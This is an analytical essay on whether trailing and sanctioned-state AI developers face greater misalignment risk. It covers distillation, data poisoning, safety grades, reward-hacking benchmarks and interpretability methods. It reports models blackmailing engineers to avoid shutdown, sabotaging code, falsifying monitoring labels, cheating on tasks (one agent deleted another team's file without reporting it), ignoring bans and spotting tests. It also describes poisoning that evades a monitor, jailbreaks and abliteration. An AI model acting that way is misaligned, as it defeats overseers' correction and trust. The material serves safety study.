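The shared-base condition protects some developers much more than others. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so a Chinese company that trains its own model on Claude's answers has a different base, and its model should not pick up hidden traits this way. A Russian firm that downloads Qwen and trains it on the outputs of another model built on the same version of Qwen does meet the condition. If that other model had become misaligned, filtering its outputs for bad content might not be enough to stop the firm's model from becoming misaligned too. Most of the Russian model families that Novaya Gazeta Europe tested were built on Qwen.

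Using a different base model doesn't fully protect a copy either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a related way of passing on traits that works across different models. Visible habits can also spread without a shared base, since a student model trained on solutions that cheat can learn to cheat no matter who wrote them. By the same logic, a copy of a well-behaved model could pick up some of its good habits.

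### The distillation accusations

US officials say Chinese companies train on American models' outputs on an enormous scale. In April 2026, a White House memo accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the memo, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026).

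On September 8, three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's Commerce Ministry called the September allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies provided no evidence. Some researchers outside the Chinese government had also complained that the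 July accusation lacked evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

There is some circumstantial evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Kimi K3 is strong at general programming but weak at hacking, and that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A model trained mostly on Claude's answers would have that gap, but so would one whose developer never prioritized hacking. Z.ai is on the agencies' list too, and Anthropic has warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking, so either distillation doesn't always leave the gap or Z.ai filled it in some other way.

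Even if all the accusations are true, they are little evidence that the students picked up hidden misalignment, because the students and teachers have different base models. Selective copying is the more likely problem. A company that collects millions of solutions to programming tasks gets few examples of the teacher declining a request or stopping to ask, so the student may learn the teacher's programming ability without its caution.

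### Contaminated training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and Anthropic notes that anyone can put material online that may end up in the training data. Nolan (2025) reports in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* that an Anthropic study found a few hundred bad documents can be enough to "poison" even the largest models. Even if someone planted the documents on purpose, a developer that unknowingly trains on them gets a model it did not intend.

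Adding clean data to a contaminated training set doesn't always help. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 contaminated examples meant to make it answer in German. On their own, the examples had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the question contained a certain cue, and never without it. The clean examples apparently help the model link the trait to the cue. In a version that used examples of cheating, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under instructions like those in the contaminated data, but not under ordinary instructions.

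A developer could therefore test a borrowed dataset by training on it separately, approve it, and then create a problem by mixing it with its own data. The effect occurs only if the bad examples share a cue that the clean ones lack. Accidental contamination might include such a cue if, say, all the bad examples came from a single source with an unusual format.

Screening the text can also fail, because data that looks harmless can still teach misalignment. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The result is weak evidence of how often this happens by chance, because Claude was trying to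 cause it and could practise against the monitor. The monitor was also only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

### Is a trailing developer less likely to notice?

Some of this evidence comes from small models. Clarke and colleagues mostly used one with 8 billion parameters, and the model that Claude corrupted was also small. But larger models may be no safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from contaminated data more readily. Emergent misalignment first appeared in GPT-4o.

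Frontier developers have had such accidents themselves. In fictional test scenarios, models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic found this behaviour in Claude 4 during the first alignment assessment it had run while a model was still in training. The company mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Every developer has access to that text. Anthropic wrote a new training dataset in response, and every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, The Next Web (2026) reports. But one test can't rule out other misbehaviour, and in July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which several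 developers' frontier models sabotaged code or falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

A trailing developer could catch obvious cases of emergent misalignment by asking its model a few hundred of the questions that reveal it, which are public and cost very little to run. But a ministry that has tuned a model for hacking might test only how well it hacks, because it has no particular reason to ask about unrelated things, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

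Misalignment that depends on a cue is harder to find. In the last row of the table above, GPT-4o gave a misaligned answer 0.41% of the time even in the revealing format. If each answer is independent, someone who asks 100 such questions has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and the chance falls below 2% with 1,000 questions. These figures assume the tester knows to ask for a Python string. A developer that did all of a model's training can search its records for likely cues, but one that downloaded somebody else's derivative usually can't, because it doesn't know what the earlier developers trained on. Trailing developers are more often in that position, so they are probably less likely to notice this kind of misalignment, even if they are just as careful.

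## Do trailing developers take fewer safety measures?

Trailing developers publish less about safety than the leaders, and outside experts give them lower grades for testing. Their models also tend to cheat more than the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. But one recent Google model cheated more than every open-weight model in the same test, and a developer that publishes nothing about safety may still do some safety work.

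### What developers publish

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 3. An A is worth 4 points and an F none. The table shows the grades overall and in three of the six areas.

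| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
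| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Risk assessment covers internal and external testing for dangerous abilities. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of much more capable systems, so it is the most relevant column here, and it is also where every company does worst.

The three leaders are clearly ahead. Nationality seems to matter much less. The three Chinese companies average 0.74 points, and the three Western companies outside the top three (Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral) average 0.77. Moonshot is not in the index.

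These grades partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it relies mainly on public information and has difficulty telling whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. This probably lowers Chinese companies' grades more, since US and European practice puts more emphasis on public documents. The reviewers did find that Z.ai has some procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models it uses internally, and that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Neither has published a safety framework, a document explaining which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

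The leaders may still take too little care, despite their better grades. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and for some, whether they pause now depends on what competitors do.

Some developers behind the frontier have published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had done so by December 2025. None is Chinese, Russian or Iranian, but the list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Naver's framework covers the threat of losing control of AI, while Meta's at the time covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons.

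A framework is also weak evidence of what a company does. xAI's framework covers loss of control and sets numerical limits for its models, but the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI or of a procedure linking a breach of those limits to release decisions. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so some of the difference in publication between American and Chinese companies may come from the law rather than from how much they care about safety.

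### What is known about Russia and Iran?

Very little is public about how Russian and Iranian developers test for misalignment, and the index covers neither country. A model could pass the Russian government's check on legality and "traditional" values and still be hard to shut down. Kasperskaya's complaint that the law ignores security suggests some people in the Russian industry see this gap. But she was describing the law, and a bank or ministry may do more than it requires.

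A developer's silence about safety testing is weak evidence that it did none. An Iranian ministry that tested its systems thoroughly would have no obvious reason to tell anyone, so from outside it would look the same as one that tested nothing. Sberbank is a partial exception because outsiders could run the tests described below on GigaChat's published weights, though they would learn about the model and not about the bank's procedures.

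### Testing before and after release

Leading companies let some outsiders examine models before release. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four Claude models for UK AISI, including preview versions of two. They gave each model the role of a research agent inside an AI company. In one test, the model had opportunities to sabotage safety research without being prompted to. In the other, the researchers placed it partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it would continue.

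UK AISI detected no spontaneous sabotage but called the overall picture mixed. It said that a model willing to continue sabotage might also start it in situations the tests did not cover. Still, this sort of test is directly relevant to loss of control, and Anthropic could have acted on a bad result before a full release. Leading companies have also let investigators in after things went wrong, as OpenAI did with Wijk and colleagues.

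Most outside tests of Chinese models have come after release. For example, the security company Irregular evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in October 2026 using the version Z.ai had already published. A bad result at that stage can warn users, but Z.ai cannot recall the weights. Z.ai may have run similar tests privately before release.

One advantage of open weights is that anyone can test a published model for as long as they like, whereas outsiders see a leading company's internal models only if the company invites them. This testing helps people decide whether to use the model, but it does not make development safer or help with a system that a security service builds and keeps to itself.

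### Refusing dangerous requests

The largest measured difference between leading and trailing models is in how often they refuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in ability, which led SaferAI's Henry Papadatos to conclude that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

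Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no more likely to refuse. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the attacks and completed three of them at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

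All of this concerns misuse, so it is only weak evidence about what the models would do unasked, but it is better evidence about the developer. Training a model to refuse the most dangerous requests is a standard precaution, and Z.ai either skipped it for these tasks or did it badly. A company that omits a precaution its customers would notice may also omit less visible ones, such as testing for sabotage. That inference is fairly weak, because Z.ai might have wanted a model that security teams could use for defence, as Hugging Face did in July.

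Leading companies' models can also be made to answer requests they are meant to refuse. A "universal jailbreak" is a wording that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. According to The Next Web, researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds of them when they tested Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. But the companies can patch models that run on their own servers.

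### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Tests of cheating are closer to the subject, because a model that cheats is doing something its developer did not intend. Such cheating, usually called reward hacking, means getting a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. It shows how often 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

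Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported it. The agent completed the task as worded, and a scorer that checked only free space would have given it full marks.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
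|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The open-weight models cheated at least four times as often as the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table. They include models from Z.ai and Moonshot, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but also from the US chipmaker Nvidia, so the problem is not limited to Chinese developers.

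The two worst models are both closed and American. Results for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, a wider spread than among the open-weight models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an earlier model from Google's cheaper line, and the company evidently either learned how to reduce cheating before it made Gemini 4 or put more effort into its more expensive models. Being behind therefore can't be the only cause of cheating, and the training a developer gives a particular model seems to matter at least as much.

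Alternatively, trailing developers may be behind in reducing cheating, as they are in ability. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and the best open-weight model's rate, 16.6%, is close to that of Opus 5. If so, trailing developers' rates should fall over the next several months without any change in how much they care about safety, provided that the methods for reducing cheating spread. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to show whether that is happening.

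The exact figures warrant some caution. Faisal notes that the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 alone is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar scores means little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests give very different rates for leading models. UK AISI counted a run as cheating when a model went outside the scope of a hacking task or broke its rules. It used an automated monitor that may miss cases, so its results are lower bounds. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and reading their written reasoning did not catch every case. UK AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not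 only on how capable the model is, which fits the spread in Google's results.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked each of the 1,518 runs. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Only one model never cheated. Kouremetis then tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, however, and an anti-cheating instruction made things worse with four models. Such an instruction costs almost nothing, so even a developer with almost no safety budget could get much of this benefit, though it couldn't rely on the instruction alone.

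GLM-5.3 also ignored an instruction of this kind. Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had used its memory of the original code. Irregular had not forbidden this, and closed models do it too. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly banned the model from writing out code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used that code to reach the right answer. Pogorelec gives no rate for these violations and no result for a closed model under the same ban, so the test doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 breaks rules more often than Claude or GPT would.

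The independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5 found more misaligned behaviour than in closed models of similar ability. Together with Gray Swan's results, this is reasonable evidence that trailing developers' current models misbehave more than the leaders' best ones. It is unclear how much this raises the chance of a catastrophe, because a model careless enough to delete a colleague's file to finish a task may or may not resist being shut down.

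Test results could also make some models look safer than they are. The Singapore safety lab Neo Research adapted a misalignment test from Anthropic and found that several Chinese models recognised it as a test and changed their behaviour, according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026). American models recognise tests too. The true difference in behaviour between trailing and leading models is larger than the measured one if the trailing models are better at recognising tests, and smaller if they are worse.

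### Is China the likelier source of an accident?

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in a 2023 essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, that China's record with disasters makes it the more likely source of an AI accident. They reasoned that institutions that have handled other hazards badly will probably handle AI badly too. That was a sensible starting point at the time, when there was little direct evidence about how Chinese developers would treat dangerous AI.

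There is more evidence now, but it gives the argument little support. The most serious known accidents of 2026 involved American companies' models. The Chinese companies' safety grades are low, but so are those of Western companies in a similar position. A country's record in other industries should count for less once its AI companies have a record of their own. It may still be a good guide to what happens after an accident, such as whether local officials report it promptly and whether other countries hear about it, which is hard to judge from the companies' grades.

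The Chinese government has also explicitly addressed loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a safety framework released in September 2024 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to the framework, future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. An expanded version released a year later added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence before taking these steps, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle.

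In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers must get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, President Xi Jinping said at a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

These texts show that Beijing has noticed the problem, but it is less clear how much they are about runaway AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security. It also cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's observation that "control" in Xi's speech means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue. The Next Web quotes Webster's view that China's rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic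 misuse.

### Do the Chinese rules change what developers do?

There is little sign yet that the agent guidelines are working. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the month after the guidelines came out and published no safety framework for it, and GLM-5.3 later broke explicit instructions in Irregular's test. This is only weak evidence that the guidelines failed. Z.ai had probably done most of the work on GLM-5.2 before they came out, and a developer can meet a duty to detect and block bad behaviour even if its model sometimes misbehaves.

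The safety index offers a little evidence in the other direction. Its reviewers wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, not leadership by the companies. The rules may account for some of the precautions these companies take. The reviewers also called it "complete passivity" for a company to leave extreme risk entirely to the government. That approach would be adequate only if the government set demanding requirements and checked that companies met them. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but this does not amount to requiring them to pass one.

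The Chinese government's treatment of open weights is better evidence of its approach to AI risk than its documents are. Webster argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so officials must not have considered the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may have been right about those models. There would be stronger evidence that the rules matter if a regulator delayed a capable model because its developer had not tested whether people could keep control of it.

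The agent guidelines apply only within China, so even strict enforcement would not affect a developer in Moscow or Tehran that runs a copy of a Chinese model.

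## Can sanctioned and isolated states acquire alignment and interpretability research?

Sanctioned states can already get most published research on alignment and interpretability, because the papers, the software and the models to practise on are free to download. Experienced researchers and the leading companies' unpublished methods are harder to get. Russia has groups that do this research, while North Korea has none that outsiders know of. Even where the research is available, a ministry or bank building a risky system may not use it.

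### What comes with a paper

Some alignment methods can be applied with little more than a paper and a few hours of work. Kouremetis's strictest anti-cheating instruction is a short text, and Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned model with 120 examples of secure code. US export rules generally exempt published research, and nobody can recall a published model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

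The leading companies don't publish all their research. Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, has written that the company considers no research area "blanket safe to publish" and weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI. If Anthropic doesn't publish why its newer models cheat less than its older ones, for example, trailing developers will have to work it out themselves.

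Interpretability also requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of Claude or GPT never see. Academics in Boston and Tehran are therefore in much the same position, because both have to study open-weight models. If a behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, both have to wait months to study it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that splits those activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train one, and the last two steps below are common ways of using it.

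1. Run billions of text fragments through the model and record the activations x at one layer.
2. Convert each list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero: f = σ(W₁x + b₁). The function σ sets small entries to zero.
3. Try to rebuild the original list from the few entries that remain: x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Adjust W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this quantity as small as possible: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the rebuilding error, the second counts the non-zero entries, and λ sets how much the count matters.
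5. Collect the passages that make a given entry large, and ask another language model what they have in common. The answer becomes that feature's label.
6. Check the label by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model runs, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

The penalty on non-zero entries forces the autoencoder to describe each fragment with a handful of features, so it does best when each feature captures something that recurs in the text.

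Alibaba's Qwen team applied the method to its own models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). For a model with 27 billion parameters, it split lists of 5,120 numbers into about 80,000 features, of which no more than 100 are active at a time. In one case, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found that a feature for Chinese text was highly active, suppressed it, and got an answer in English. Researchers could search for features linked to deception in the same way, though deception is much harder to confirm than a switch of language. Lieberum and colleagues called the technique immature in 2024 and noted that researchers had not agreed on how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

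### What it costs

A single autoencoder takes little compute. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s for one layer of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 hours on one newer H100. At 116 GPU-hours per layer, four A100s could produce autoencoders for all 28 layers of the Qwen model in 34 days.

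Complete sets of autoencoders take far more computation and storage. Gemma Scope contains over 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than 20% of the computation used for GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage for activations. By a rough calculation, 60 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do that much arithmetic in a month, but the activations would fill more than 1,100 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models, took about 110 petabytes of storage.

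For a very large model, most of the computation goes into running it to collect activations:

Operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per fragment × number of fragments

If a model uses 50 billion of its parameters on each fragment, processing 8 billion fragments takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 28 hours on 20 H100s at the same 40%. If each layer produces 7,000 four-byte numbers per fragment, storing the activations takes 224 terabytes for one layer and over 13 petabytes for 60. A ministry with enough hardware to run a model like Kimi K3 could therefore probably study a few of its layers too.

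For smaller models, somebody else has already paid.

| Free set of autoencoders | Models covered | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 27 billion parameters |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 27 billion |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 35 billion |

Qwen-Scope matters most here because so many Russian models are built on Qwen. It mostly covers versions without chat training, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds autoencoders for the chat versions of several small Qwen3 models. These autoencoders were trained on public text that anyone can reuse. A firm's further training may still change what some features mean. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is 12 times as large as the biggest model covered in the table, and Kimi K3 is 80 times as large.

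### Reading neurons directly

Developers may not need autoencoders for everything. A neuron is a single unit in a model's network. Researchers largely gave up on interpreting models by finding out what each neuron does, because neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Several results from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on interpreting individual neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire,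 saw similar results in Kimi K3, but he calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that one neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

The second part of that study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is more practical. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its parent. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and they applied it to models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. The neurons themselves need no extra training or labelled examples. A developer that downloads somebody else's derivative of Qwen can also download the parent and make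 this comparison, even without the training records.

Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and large models have more neurons to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons a model must keep on each fragment of text to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, even though it needed a smaller share of its neurons (21.5% compared with 37.9%). That doesn't contradict Cammarata, since each neuron could still be easy to understand, but someone has to describe them all. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write the descriptions, and a trailing developer could presumably use an open-weight model for that.

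### What sanctions block

Sanctions interfere more with contact between researchers than with reading published research. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, announced a ban on papers from institutions under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the ban covered the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. Caixin Global reported that senior researchers resigned in protest and that the China Computer Federation urged members to disengage unless the rule changed. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reported that China's largest science association announced a boycott on March 27 and accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

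NeurIPS backed down and apologised, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said that its policy matched those of other publishers and conferences. According to The Transmitter, the original notice linked to a US Treasury page covering more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and the organisers replaced that link with one to the list of sanctioned people and companies.

This correction probably helped Chinese companies more than Russian institutions. NeurIPS still welcomes only "compliant" institutions, and in 2022 the United States blocked Sberbank and Skoltech, a Moscow technical university. Their researchers can still post papers online and read everyone else's, but they lose reviewers' criticism and conversations about what people tried and why it failed.

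Researchers now write down more of that know-how. Lieberum and colleagues published their settings, explained which values make training fail, and gave the disk speed needed to keep the chips supplied with data. The Qwen team reported discarding extremely large activations, which often occur at the first fragment of a text. Coding agents can also help with the engineering. But papers are less useful for judging which odd result is worth a month of work, which people usually learn from someone more experienced.

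Sanctioned states can lose technical specialists to emigration. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had gone abroad, roughly a tenth of the country's IT workforce. Some emigrants keep working with colleagues at home, so Russia has not lost all of their expertise.

Access to US services is also unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in Russia, Iran or North Korea, although intermediaries can get around that. In 2019 the code-sharing site GitHub restricted accounts in Iran because of US sanctions, then restored full service in 2021 after obtaining a licence. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam reports that the company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both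 models worldwide. Safety researchers in allied countries lost access too.

### The work that already exists

Russian groups have used foreign models and tools for interpretability research. In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov of T-Tech, which belongs to the same group as T-Bank, presented a method for tracking features from one layer of a model to the next. They tested it on Gemma 2 with Google's free autoencoders. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), Galichin and colleagues at Skoltech and AIRI, a Moscow institute backed by Sberbank, searched a DeepSeek model for features linked to reasoning. Strengthening some of these features made the model reason better.

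Yandex has a longer record. In 2019 Voita, then at Yandex, and colleagues showed that a translation model relies mainly on a few specialised parts to relate words to one another. Voita later joined Meta.

Researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Iran worked with colleagues abroad on *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2024), which presents a method for detecting image classifiers with hidden backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, so detecting one is similar to finding misalignment that appears only in response to a cue, though in a much simpler kind of model.

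This evidence shows that both countries have capable people, but not that their work reaches the developers who need it. For example, a paper from AIRI doesn't help a security service that never tests its chatbot.

North Korea is far behind in AI research. Its institutions contributed to only 161 publications that may involve AI from 2017 to 2023, compared with about 860,000 for China, and it ranked 145th of 160 countries. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warns that such counts leave out domestic journals and don't measure technical ability directly. North Korean researchers have still written AI papers with people at institutions in at least 12 countries, including the United States, South Korea and Germany, according to *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*. An earlier survey, 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial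 Intelligence Research* (2024), suggests that sanctions may stop the country from buying hardware while it keeps up with AI developments elsewhere. North Korea does not appear to be interested in alignment.

A developer can learn interpretability without caring about catastrophe. The Qwen team used interpretability features to stop models from switching languages or repeating themselves endlessly, which any company selling a chatbot would want. Russian banks therefore have a commercial reason to train people in the method, and those people could later look for deception if asked. A ministry with a small hacking tool and no paying customers has less reason to train them.

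### Should the leaders help?

The case for helping these states is that an accident in Russia or Iran could harm everyone else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that a leading country may gain by sharing a safety technology even if it gets nothing back, as the United States did when it described early nuclear locks to the Soviet Union. The paper names four risks of joint work: it could advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. It then assesses four areas of research against these risks.

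| Area | What rivals might share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident | States bend the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Computing clusters, testing software | The rival uses the computing power to build stronger models |
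| Evaluations | Benchmarks, joint tests | Tricks for drawing out a model's full ability also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easiest areas to share, but they don't rule out the other two areas they consider. They assess only the risks and leave the benefits for later work. They focus on the United States and China, whose researchers co-author more papers than those of any other two countries. Cooperation with Iran or North Korea would have almost no existing collaboration to build on.

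Interpretability and alignment training are not among the four areas, but sharing research on them carries the same risks. Sharing work on open-weight models reveals few secrets, and outsiders can inspect published software for backdoors. The more serious risk is that the research will improve a rival's models. Qwen-Scope exists partly to improve Qwen, and Galichin and colleagues used the same method to improve a model's reasoning. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human preferences, which makes a model both safer and more useful.

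Interpretability research can also make models less safe. Research that identified how models represent refusal internally helped people understand safety training, but it also led to abliteration, a technique for suppressing a model's refusals.

Another objection is that safer systems may tempt a developer to take more chances. If a method halves the risk of each deployment but the developer responds by deploying twice as many systems, the total risk stays about the same. A security service might connect an agent to a military network only because its engineers believe they can now control it. The two sides would mainly have to settle how strong this effect would be, which is unknown. Better safety methods reduce the risk if a developer would deploy the system anyway, but may increase it if the developer is holding back because the system is unreliable.

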